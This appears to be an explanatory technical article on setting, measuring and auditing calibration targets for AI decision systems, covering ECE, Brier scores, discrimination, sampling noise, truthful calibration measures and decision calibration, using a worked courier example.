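# Calibration as an explicit objective for AI decision systems: how the target is set, measured and traded off

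## What a calibration target is

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities that a forecaster or computer system states and how often the events happen. A weather service's forecasts of a 30% chance of rain are calibrated if it rains on about 30 of every 100 days that get that forecast. The same test applies to a bank's model of which borrowers will default, a hospital's warning score, or a language model that adds "80% sure" to an answer. People act on these numbers, and a lender who prices a loan for a 5% risk of default loses money if such borrowers default 10% of the time.

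A calibration target is a written requirement that sets how closely a system's probabilities must match outcomes, and on which cases. A calibration audit compares the probabilities with outcomes to determine whether the system meets the target. Writing a good target is harder than the rain example suggests, mostly because a system can be perfectly calibrated and still give no useful information.

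The idea comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a score for statements such as "70% chance of rain" and compared 85 such forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained about half the time when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the mathematics of such scores from a general result by McCarthy in 1956 to the 1970s, when meteorologists, economists and psychologists all used them and Savage made them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid described a forecaster as well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events to which he assigns a 30% probability occur in the long run. Dawid noted that experienced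 weather forecasters mostly met this standard.

### The definition

Write $y = 1$ if the event happens and $y = 0$ if it does not, and let $p$ be the probability that the system stated beforehand. The system is calibrated when

$$P(y = 1 \mid p) = p$$

for every value of $p$ that it issues. In words: collect all the cases that received the same $p$, and a share $p$ of them turn out positive.

The condition applies to groups of cases that share a forecast, so nobody has to say what the "true" probability of rain in Denver was on a particular Tuesday. Dawid counts this as an advantage, since it is doubtful that forecasters could agree on that probability. The drawback is that the definition covers only the system's output. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, stress that calibration does not measure how much the system has learned from its input.

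Many AI systems pick an answer and attach a confidence to it. The event to check is then "is this answer right?", and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the system's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. The formula works just as well for a language model that writes its confidence out as a number, provided something can mark the answers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a program does the marking, comparing each answer with a known solution and recording a 1 or a 0.

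With more than two possible answers, this version is weak because it constrains only the probability of the first choice. A classifier can be right on 80% of the cases where it gives its first choice 0.8 and still divide the remaining 0.2 badly among the other options. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, uses the stricter condition that the stated probability of every option must match its frequency.

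### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Take an invented courier company whose system predicts whether a parcel will arrive on the promised day. Over some period it makes 1,000 predictions and uses only two values:

| Stated probability | Parcels | On time | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 160 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 800 | 480 | 0.6 |

A reliability diagram plots the last column against the first. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. The courier's point for 0.6 is on the diagonal, but the point for 0.9 is 0.1 below it, so the system is overconfident about the parcels to which it gives the highest probability. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many cases each point represents, so a large gap may affect a few parcels or most of them.

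Expected calibration error (ECE) puts the counts back in. Divide the predictions into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar stated probability. For bin $B_m$, with $|B_m|$ of the $n$ predictions in it, take the gap between the observed share of positives (or of right answers), $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the average stated probability, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. Then average the gaps, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

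For the courier this is $0.2 \times |0.8 - 0.9| + 0.8 \times |0.6 - 0.6| = 0.02$.

Most systems issue a continuous range of probabilities, so somebody has to choose the bins. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), for example, uses 15 bins of equal width. The choice matters because a forecast that is too high and another that is too low cancel out if they land in the same bin, and because chance alone produces gaps in bins with few outcomes.

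### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

ECE is reasonable to measure but a poor choice of reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a system can push its ECE towards zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Brier had the human form of this problem in mind in 1950. Forecasters whose superiors graded them had learned to work out which forecast would score best instead of what the weather would be. He called this "hedging" and wanted a score that gave them no reason to do it.

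Such a score is a proper scoring rule. Let $S(p, q)$ be the penalty a forecaster should expect if she believes the event has probability $q$ but reports $p$. The rule is proper if $S(q, q) \le S(p, q)$ for every $p$ and $q$, so that no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one. It is strictly proper if only the honest report reaches the minimum. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state the same condition for rewards instead of penalties. They credit the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea to Good in 1952.

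The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(y_t - p_t)^2$$

Lower is better. That it is strictly proper takes two lines to prove. The event happens with probability $q$ and costs $(1-p)^2$; otherwise the cost is $p^2$. So

$$S(p,q) = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term does not depend on the report $p$, and the first is zero only at $p = q$.

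Many sensible-looking scores fail this test. One is the absolute difference $|y - p|$, used in place of the square. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% has an expected loss of 0.42 if she reports 0.7 but only 0.30 if she reports 1, so she can lower her expected loss by exaggerating. The other common score that passes is the logarithmic loss, $-\log$ of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

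Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure for a yes/no event. Both versions are in use, so anyone setting a target for the Brier score needs to state which one they are using.

### Reliability, resolution, uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Suppose the system issues $K$ distinct values $P_k$, each $n_k$ times, with observed share $\bar{o}_k$ in each group and base rate $\bar{o}$ (the share of positives among all cases). Then

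$$B = \underbrace{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{o}_k - P_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The reliability term is a calibration error that uses squared differences where ECE uses absolute ones. It is zero for a calibrated system, so a small value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how much the groups differ from the overall average, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the cases, so it is the same for any system.

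The courier's base rate is $640/1000 = 0.64$. Reliability is $0.2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.002$, resolution is $0.2 \times 0.16^2 + 0.8 \times 0.04^2 = 0.0064$, and uncertainty is $0.64 \times 0.36 = 0.2304$. The Brier score is therefore $0.002 - 0.0064 + 0.2304 = 0.226$. Averaging the 1,000 squared errors directly gives the same figure.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short derivation that also makes the terms easier to interpret. Applied to the courier, it compares the original forecasts with two others: corrected forecasts, which replace each stated value with the share observed in its group (0.8 and 0.6), and a constant forecast of the base rate. Their Brier scores are 0.224 and 0.2304. Reliability is how much the correction would lower the courier's score, $0.226 - 0.224$. Resolution is how much lower the corrected forecasts score than the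 constant forecast, $0.2304 - 0.224$. Uncertainty is the constant forecast's score. If the system issues continuous probabilities and an auditor bins them, the three terms no longer combine to give the exact Brier score, because forecasts within a bin differ.

Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score for finitely many outcomes, not just squared error, splits in the same way, so a lower calibration error always improves the score if resolution does not change.

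### Why calibration needs a companion

Suppose the courier replaces the system with a label that reads "64%" on every parcel. All parcels now fall into one group, 64% of them arrive on time, and the ECE is exactly zero. But the forecast is useless to anyone who wants to know which parcels will be late. Authors have made this point for decades. Dawid describes a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day, and Ferrer and Ramos describe a classifier that always outputs the overall class frequencies.

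The constant forecast lacks discrimination, the ability to rank positive cases above negative ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For the courier, if we pair a random punctual parcel with a random late one, the punctual parcel has the higher probability in 22% of pairs and the two tie in 69%. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 0.57.

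| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As issued (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.02 | 0.226 | 0.57 |
| Corrected (0.8 and 0.6) | 0 | 0.224 | 0.57 |
| Base rate on every parcel (0.64) | 0 | 0.2304 | 0.50 |

If the courier used ECE alone, it would choose the constant prediction over its own system. The Brier score correctly ranks the system as better, but only by a small margin because the system does not discriminate well.

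AUROC has the opposite weakness. Halving all of the courier's probabilities leaves it at 0.57. Papers therefore often report several measures together. *CALIBER* (2026), which studies the confidence of language models before and after they reason, reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score because a system can be well calibrated on average and still fail to tell its successes from its failures.

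A calibration target therefore needs a second requirement. This could be a minimum AUROC, or a lower Brier score than always forecasting the base rate would get, which by the decomposition means that resolution must exceed the reliability term. Gneiting and Raftery offer a more ambitious formula from their earlier work, which maximizes the sharpness of the forecasts, meaning how concentrated they are, with calibration as a constraint.

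Siegert advises against using the long-run average as the comparison forecast when outcomes show a trend or seasonal pattern, because it is too easy to beat. In his example of European summer temperature forecasts, replacing the long-run average with a simple forecast from the previous year's temperature cut the measured resolution from 0.079 to 0.043 kelvin, so almost half of the apparent skill had come from using a weak comparison.

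### Five choices in a written target

"The system shall be well calibrated" is not yet a target, because two honest auditors could reach opposite verdicts on it. The courier might write this instead:

> For domestic parcels posted between January and March, the stated probability of delivery by 6 p.m. on the promised day must have an expected calibration error of at most 0.03 over ten equal-width bins, and a lower Brier score than always predicting the base rate for the same parcels.

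The sentence specifies the outcome, the population, the error measure, the tolerance and the period, and adds a companion requirement. Changing any one of these may change whether the same predictions pass.

The outcome has to be something an auditor can look up. "On time" could mean a first delivery attempt or a parcel in the customer's hands, and probabilities that are calibrated for one definition will be too high or too low for the other. For a language model, defining the outcome means deciding who or what marks an answer as right.

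Calibration depends on both the system and the population it is applied to. Suppose that half of the 800 parcels given a 0.6 chance of arriving on time go to city addresses, where 300 of 400 arrive on time, and half to the countryside, where 180 of 400 do. The forecast matches the overall share of 0.6, but it is 15 percentage points too low in the city and 15 too high in the countryside. Dawid describes a forecaster who each day quotes the frequency of rain so far. His forecasts will end up calibrated over the whole record, but if rainy days cluster, they will still be wrong on days that follow rain. Multicalibration is a stronger target that closes such gaps by requiring calibration within many overlapping subgroups.

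The population also affects which scores are comparable. Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only on exactly the same set of situations, because some situations are harder to predict than others. If only 2% of parcels were ever late, a constant forecast of 2% would get a Brier score of about 0.02, far better than the courier's 0.226, despite having no skill.

The error measure determines what counts as a failure. ECE averages the error over bins, while maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues suggest for high-risk uses, takes the error in the worst bin. The courier's ECE is 0.02 and its maximum error is 0.10, so with a tolerance of 0.03 it passes on ECE and fails on maximum error. Some tolerance is necessary because perfect calibration can't be achieved in practice. The tolerance should reflect how much an error harms the people who use the number, and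 for parcels a gap of ten percentage points may not matter.

The last part of the target is the period it covers. A system calibrated on January's deliveries may be far off in the Christmas rush, so whoever sets the target has to specify which months count and how often to repeat the check.

### Three places where a target can enter a system

The first is the training objective. Developers usually train classifiers to minimize cross-entropy, which is the average logarithmic loss. Since this is a proper score, most probabilistic classifiers are already trained on an objective that rewards accurate probabilities. This does not guarantee calibration on new cases. Guo and colleagues found that, late in the training of a 110-layer image classifier, its error rate on unseen images kept falling, from 29% to 27%, while its logarithmic loss on them got worse. The network, they wrote, "learns better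 classification accuracy at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". Their networks are now dated, but the same gap can appear wherever a model can fit its training data almost perfectly. Training rewards accurate probabilities only on the training cases, and such a model can predict those with almost no uncertainty.

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's probabilities using a function fitted to known outcomes, without changing the model itself. Dawid gives the simplest version, which goes back at least to Cox in 1958. If it rains on 20% of the days when a forecaster says 30%, read his 30% as 20%. Histogram binning makes this correction separately for each bin of probabilities. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Platt scaling works on the model's raw score $z$, which a sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a probability, and replaces $\sigma(z)$ with $\sigma(az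 + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Temperature scaling divides $z$ by a single fitted constant, the temperature. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) explains that the best temperature for an overconfident network is typically above 1, which makes its probabilities less extreme.

The function's flexibility matters even in the courier's small example. A temperature of about 1.6 lowers the 0.9 to the correct 0.8, but it also lowers the 0.6, which was already correct, to 0.56, so ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.03. Platt scaling, with $a = 0.55$ and $b = 0.18$, gets both groups right.

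Recalibration is easy because its aim is narrow. Zhu and Ebert write in a guide to forecast verification that statistical correction can always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. A research assistant built on a language model shows roughly this pattern. In *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025), isotonic regression cut the ECE from 0.325 to 0.164, while a measure of how well confidence filters out errors barely moved, from 0.079 to 0.076 (lower is better). The improved ECE still means an average gap of 16 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The correction also has to be tested on outcomes that were not used to fit it. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* fits the temperature on a random half of the questions, measures ECE on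 the other half, and repeats this 20 times.

A calibration target can also be used in an acceptance test, in which an auditor checks whether the finished system meets the written target. Ferrer and Ramos object to this use. They would use calibration measures only during development, to diagnose whether recalibration would help, and not to judge the finished system. If one system has a lower calibration error and another has a lower error rate, those two measures don't determine which to deploy. An average proper score does, because it reflects the losses from decisions that somebody would make using the probabilities.

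The objection is sound for choosing between systems on the same cases. In the courier's table, the constant forecast has the better ECE even though it is useless. The objection is less convincing when people will take the stated number at face value and cannot correct it. The reliability term is only 0.002 of the courier's total Brier score of 0.226, less than 1%, so parcels marked 90% could arrive 80% of the time with almost no effect on whether the system meets a Brier score limit. A target that includes a calibration measure can catch this error, as long as it also includes the companion requirement that rules out the constant forecast.

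## Measuring calibration error from a limited number of outcomes

Whether the courier meets its target depends partly on luck. If a fair coin is tossed 100 times, a forecast of 0.5 for heads is perfect, yet the share of heads misses 0.5 by about 0.04 on average. ECE uses the absolute size of each bin's miss, so chance misses in different bins add up instead of cancelling, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a measured ECE above zero.

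For a bin with $n$ cases and a true rate $p$, the average gap due to chance is roughly $0.8\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Suppose the courier had a perfectly calibrated system whose 1,000 forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each of the ten bins in the written target would hold about 100 parcels, and the measured ECE would average 0.032. The system would therefore fail the tolerance of 0.03 in slightly more than half of all audits. With 10,000 parcels, the average ECE would fall to 0.01.

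Using fewer bins reduces the noise but lets more real errors cancel out. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) distinguishes these effects as statistical bias, which comes from having few outcomes, and binning bias, which comes from averaging within bins. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, balance them by using about $T^{1/3}$ bins for $T$ forecasts, or about 10 bins for 1,000 forecasts and 100 for a million. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, so making it ten times smaller takes about a thousand times as many outcomes.

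Changing the number of bins can shift the measured calibration error by as much as a typical tolerance. On synthetic data, *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) found that ECE with fixed bins varied by up to 0.02 between 5 and 50 bins. That shift was small compared with the simulated classifier's ECE of about 0.43, but it could determine whether the courier passes.

The noise also distorts comparisons between systems. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) shows that the upward bias grows as the true error shrinks, so ECE is least reliable for the best-calibrated systems. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the overestimate can differ between models, so the model with the lower measured error may not be the better calibrated one.

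### Better bins, intervals and tests

Many systems make most of their forecasts near 0 or 1, so equal-width bins in the middle contain few cases and give very noisy estimates of the calibration gap. The simplest fix is to use equal-count bins, made by sorting the forecasts and dividing them into groups of the same size.

An auditor can also estimate the chance part and subtract it. This is easy for squared gaps. In a bin with $n_b$ cases and observed share $\bar{o}_b$, the auditor subtracts $\bar{o}_b(1-\bar{o}_b)/(n_b-1)$ from the squared gap. For the courier, this lowers the reliability term from 0.002 to 0.0016, so about a fifth of it was probably noise. Absolute gaps are harder to correct, and *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* calls its own correction for them a heuristic. Corrected estimates can be slightly negative, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*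 (2025) notes. *V-ECE* (2026) instead fits a correction to the forecasts on one part of the data and measures how much it improves them on the rest. A badly fitted correction can only lower this estimate, whereas noise raises the usual ECE.

A confidence interval shows how much the noise matters. In the courier's 0.9 group, 160 of 200 parcels arrived on time, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 86%, below the stated 90%. In the 0.6 group, 480 of 800 arrived on time, and the interval of 57% to 63% contains the stated 60%. An interval for the overall error is harder to construct because of the bias, and *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) constructs one for the version that squares the gaps.

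A hypothesis test measures how often a calibrated system would produce gaps as large as those observed. The auditor can estimate this by treating the stated probabilities as true, simulating new outcomes from them a few thousand times, and computing the ECE each time. For the courier, about a quarter of the simulated ECEs reach the measured 0.02, so the test does not detect miscalibration.

A test on the 0.9 group alone detects the miscalibration. If 0.9 were the right probability, 160 or fewer of the 200 parcels would arrive on time in less than one audit in 10,000. The test on ECE missed this because the other group has 80% of the weight in the courier's ECE, and the noise from that group is large enough to hide the error in the 0.9 group. Banks test default models separately for each grade of borrower, for example with the Jeffreys test. Separate tests need stricter thresholds because,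 with ten groups and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, a calibrated system fails at least one test in 40% of audits.

A calibration test checks for evidence of miscalibration, while an error estimate measures its size. *T-Cal* (2022) compared the two for recalibrated image classifiers and found no clear relation between the debiased error and the test result. A test may miss a serious error when the sample is small, and it will reject a system for an error too small to matter when the sample is huge. A written target therefore needs a tolerance as well as a test, and an auditor can say with confidence that a system meets the target only if the whole interval for the error lies below the tolerance.

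### How misreporting lowers the measured error

The noise in ECE also gives forecasters a reason to misreport. In the audit of 1,000 parcels where the flawless system averaged an ECE of 0.032, a forecaster who ignored all information and put 0.5 on every parcel would fill only one bin, average 0.013, and pass about 94% of the time. The constant forecast is also calibrated, but it scores better than the honest one only because it fills fewer bins, which reduces the effect of chance on ECE.

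For example, suppose one parcel has a 25% chance of arriving on time, another has a 75% chance, and the outcomes are independent. An honest forecaster reports 0.25 and 0.75, so each parcel forms its own group, with an expected gap of $0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. A forecaster who reports 0.5 for both has a gap of 0.5 if both parcels arrive on time or neither does, which happens with probability 3/8, and no gap otherwise. This forecaster's expected ECE is 0.1875, half that of the honest forecaster.

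Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, work through this pair for several measures. One is smooth calibration error, which multiplies each case's error by a weight that may change only gradually with the forecast, and then takes the largest average that any such weighting can produce. Another is their own measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). The table gives expected errors and adds a third forecaster, who is miscalibrated:

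| Reports for the two parcels | Calibrated? | ECE | Smooth calibration error | ATB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.75 (honest) | Yes | 0.375 | 0.234 | 0.094 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | Yes | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.094 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | No | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.096 |

Under the first two measures, even the miscalibrated forecaster beats the honest one. Hartline and colleagues prove more generally that, for ECE, binned ECE, smooth calibration error and several related measures, replacing every report with the average report never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes are. For ECE, this is because a constant forecast's error is the absolute value of the overall average gap, which cannot exceed the average of the absolute gaps.

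A developer who picks the version of a model with the lowest ECE on a small validation set will tend to pick one that bunches its forecasts together, even without intending to cheat.

### The averaged two-bin error

A calibration measure is truthful if no report has a lower expected error than the true probabilities. This is the condition for a proper scoring rule, applied to a measure of calibration. The Brier score meets it but cannot serve as a calibration measure, since a calibrated forecaster's Brier score does not approach zero as outcomes accumulate. ATB does both jobs. To compute it for reports $r_1, \dots, r_T$ and outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_T$:

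1. Draw a cut-off $q$ at random between 0 and 1.
2. Put the cases with reports below $q$ in one bin and the rest in the other.
3. In each bin, add up the errors $r_t - y_t$ with their signs, and square the total.
4. Add the two squares and divide by $T^2$.
5. Average the result over all values of $q$.

As a formula,

$$\text{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{1}{T^2}\left(\Bigl(\sum_{t:\,r_t<q}(r_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{t:\,r_t\ge q}(r_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2\right)\right].$$

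The calculation doesn't require choosing bins. Sorting the reports and going through them in order is enough, because the result changes only when $q$ passes one of them.

To see why ATB is truthful, fix a cut-off and look at one bin. Let $p_t$ be the true probability for case $t$. The total error in the bin has an average of $\sum(r_t - p_t)$, which is zero for honest reports, and a variance of $\sum p_t(1-p_t)$, because the variances of independent outcomes add. The expected square is the squared average plus the variance. Summing over both bins gives

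$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ATB}(r,y)] = \text{ATB}(r,p) + \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(1-p_t).$$

The last term is the chance part. It covers every case once, however the reports divide the cases between bins, so a forecaster cannot shrink it by misreporting. The first term is never negative and is zero when reports are honest. Under binned ECE with squared gaps, a forecaster can reduce the chance part by misreporting so that bins merge, because the measure divides each bin's squared total by the bin's size. Hartline and colleagues show that equal-count bins also prevent this, since every bin then has the same size whatever the forecaster reports.

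In the table, ATB gives the same score to the honest forecaster and the one who says 0.5 twice, because both are calibrated for that pair of parcels. Their expected scores differ if an auditor draws the two parcels at random from a large stock, half of each kind. The honest forecaster's expected ATB stays at 0.094, while the constant forecaster's rises to 0.125. In general, a calibrated forecaster's expected ATB is its expected Brier score divided by $T$. The honest forecaster's advantage therefore becomes tiny in large samples, so a target based on ATB still needs a separate requirement for discrimination.

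ATB is closely tied to smooth calibration error, which for the true distribution of forecasts and outcomes is

$$\text{smCal} = \sup_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[w(r)\,(r-y)\bigr],$$

where $w$ ranges over functions with values between $-1$ and 1 and a slope of at most 1. Without the slope limit this would be ECE. The limit means that a tiny change in the forecasts cannot cause a jump in the error, as happens with ECE when two equal forecasts become slightly different and so fall into separate groups. Hartline and colleagues prove that

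$$\tfrac{2}{9}\,\text{smCal}^2 \le \text{ATB} \le 6\,\text{smCal},$$

so one is near zero exactly when the other is. Two bins are enough because averaging over many cut-offs builds up any gradual weighting out of steps.

They also turn ATB into a test that accepts a system if its ATB is at most $1/T$. A calibrated system passes at least three times out of four, and the smallest error the test can reliably detect is of the order of $1/\sqrt{T}$. No test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For the courier, the 0.9 group contributes a total error of 20 parcels and the 0.6 group none, so ATB is $20^2/1000^2 = 0.0004$. This is below the threshold of 0.001, so the courier passes, even though the test on the 0.9 group alone decisively showed miscalibration. If the same pattern held over 10,000 parcels, ATB would still be 0.0004 but the threshold would be 0.0001, so the courier would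 fail. ATB is a good choice when the forecaster may adapt to the measure, but an auditor who suspects a particular group should test it directly.

The proof assumes independent outcomes. If one broken-down van delays 50 parcels, those 50 outcomes provide much less information than 50 independent deliveries would, and every formula so far in this section understates the noise.

### Forecasts made one after another

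The argument for ATB also assumes that the forecaster makes all its reports before seeing any outcome. A weather service or a system that forecasts daily sales sees each day's outcome before it reports again, and it can use later forecasts to offset earlier errors in its calibration record.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, August 2026) gives an example with three blocks of equal length. Outcomes are fair coin flips in the first block, all 0 in the second, and all 1 in the third. If each block has 100 rounds and 54 of the flips come up 1, an honest forecaster, who reports 0.5, then 0, then 1, has an ECE of $0.04/3 \approx 0.013$. A strategic forecaster who also reports 0.5 on eight of the certain zeros has an ECE of exactly zero, because 54 of the 108 outcomes forecast at 0.5 are now positive. This strategy worsens the Brier score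 from 0.083 to 0.090.

The paper proves that no measure can rule out such gains completely if a calibrated system's expected error goes to zero as outcomes accumulate and a miscalibrated system's does not. For example, if $n$ coin flips all happen to come up 0 and are followed by $n$ rounds that are certain to be 1, an honest forecaster's record looks terrible, because all $n$ forecasts of 0.5 were followed by 0. A forecaster who keeps reporting 0.5 during the certain rounds gets a record that looks perfectly calibrated. This example covers measures that ignore the order of the rounds, and a longer argument extends the result to the rest.

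But such histories are extremely rare, with a probability of $2^{-n}$ in this example, so the expected gain can be very small. Gokul and colleagues construct measures that come close to truthfulness. They take smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for sampling noise, set negative results to zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. Misreporting can then lower the expected error only by a proportion that shrinks almost exponentially with the number of rounds. Plain ECE is easy to game when forecasts are made in sequence, but an auditor who reports the Brier score next to it can see how much accuracy is lost through gaming.

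### Errors measured by the decisions they affect

The same gap of ten percentage points may worsen one person's decision without affecting another's. Suppose a shop can use the courier or a more expensive driver who is always on time. It values a punctual courier parcel at 1, a late one at 0, and the driver's delivery, net of the extra price, at 0.85. The shop trusts the forecast of 0.9 and picks the courier, but gets 0.8 on average, which is 0.05 less per parcel than the driver would have given it. A shop that values the driver at 0.5 or 0.95 loses nothing, because it would make the same choice at 0.8 as at 0.9.

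*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a definition. It starts with a set of loss functions and the decision rules that would be best for them. A system is decision calibrated for that set if the average loss a user computes from the forecasts equals the average loss the user actually suffers. The user then cannot do better by switching to another rule in the set, and knows the average loss in advance, which is useful when outcomes arrive late or never.

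Older definitions of calibration are special cases of decision calibration. Calibration of a classifier's top answer is decision calibration for users who either accept the answer or say "I don't know" at a fixed penalty. Calibration of the full list of class probabilities covers every possible user, but checking it can require a sample that grows exponentially with the number of classes. If users choose among a limited number of actions, the required sample grows only polynomially in the number of actions and classes. A constant forecast can also be decision-calibrated, so Zhao and colleagues require that their recalibration does not worsen the squared error. The guarantees hold on average over the population, not for an individual patient or parcel.

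Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss (CDL), from 2024, summarizes this in one number. It is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain by not taking the forecasts at face value. For the courier, a shop that values the driver at just under 0.9 loses almost 0.1 per parcel on a fifth of the parcels, so CDL is at least 0.02. Hu and Wu proved that CDL is at most twice the ECE, so the courier's is at most 0.04.

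CDL takes the worst case over all users. An organization that knows its own costs can use them directly. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* replaces the absolute gap in each bin with a cost that differs for forecasts that are too high and too low. Its worked example has 100 patients in five groups by predicted cancer risk:

| Average predicted risk | Patients | Actual cancer rate | Share of ECE | Cost if underprediction counts five times |
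|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| 0.35 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.015 | 0.075 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 25 | 0.85 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Total | 100 | | 0.0675 | 0.1275 |

The ten patients in the third group account for 22% of the ECE but 59% of the cost, so the cost measure shows more clearly where to start.

Using the same measure as a training goal, however, conflicts with honest reporting. One of the paper's methods retrains the model many times on resampled data to get a range of estimates for each patient. With these costs, it then picks the estimate five-sixths of the way up the range, so the forecast is deliberately biased upward. A doctor who reads the forecast as a probability and also applies a cautious treatment threshold would count the cost of a missed cancer twice. It seems safer to keep the forecasts honest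 and apply the costs in the audit and the decision.

### What no finite sample can audit

CDL offers the guarantee users want, but an auditor cannot measure it from outcomes without further assumptions. Bairaktari and colleagues give an example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3 and never repeat. Each forecast then has only one outcome, so a rule chosen in hindsight can pick the best action for every outcome, and a user who trusted the forecasts appears to have lost a lot by comparison. The CDL of the sample is at least 1/9 however many outcomes the auditor collects, although the true value is zero.

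In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (November 2025), Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues work out when the problem goes away. They allow users to correct the forecasts only in ways that belong to a given family, and they measure CDL relative to that family. They define two tasks. A tester must reject systems whose CDL is above one level and accept those whose CDL is below a lower level. An auditor, in their narrower sense of the word, must reject the same systems but only has to accept those with a small ECE, which is easier.

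The number of outcomes needed depends on how flexible the family of corrections is. Each correction defines a yes/no rule that labels a forecast "yes" if its corrected value is at least 0.5. The VC dimension $d$ is the largest number of forecasts that these rules can label in every possible way. About $d/\varepsilon^2$ outcomes, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to test CDL to within $\varepsilon$. Even distinguishing perfect calibration from a CDL above 1/8 requires at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ outcomes.

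For corrections that never reverse the order of two forecasts, $d$ is 1, since each yes/no rule is a cut-off. An auditor can therefore test whether any correction of this kind, including Platt scaling and isotonic regression, would help users. For corrections with a slope of at most 1, $d$ is infinite, because such a function can cross 0.5 any number of times if its waves are small enough, and the yes/no rule turns each crossing into a change of decision. An auditor cannot audit CDL for this family with any finite sample, and the same is true of ECE without bins. Binned ECE is a different quantity that an auditor can estimate, so a target has to specify its bins.

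There are two main ways around the obstacle. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose cutoff calibration error, the largest total error over any interval of forecasts. When it is small, users would gain little from any order-preserving correction, and its estimation error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. Bairaktari and colleagues instead ask users to round the forecasts before acting on them, and propose a measure, SCDL, that covers every correction a user could make after rounding. Their objection that order-preserving corrections cannot detect systematic overconfidence seems too strong, since temperature scaling preserves order and is designed to fix overconfidence. However, cutoff calibration error can miss a system whose forecasts alternate between too high and too low at many closely spaced values, because each value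 accounts for only a few cases and the errors largely cancel over any longer interval. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) claims that another measure, rankECE, is both testable and actionable.

### What an audit report should state

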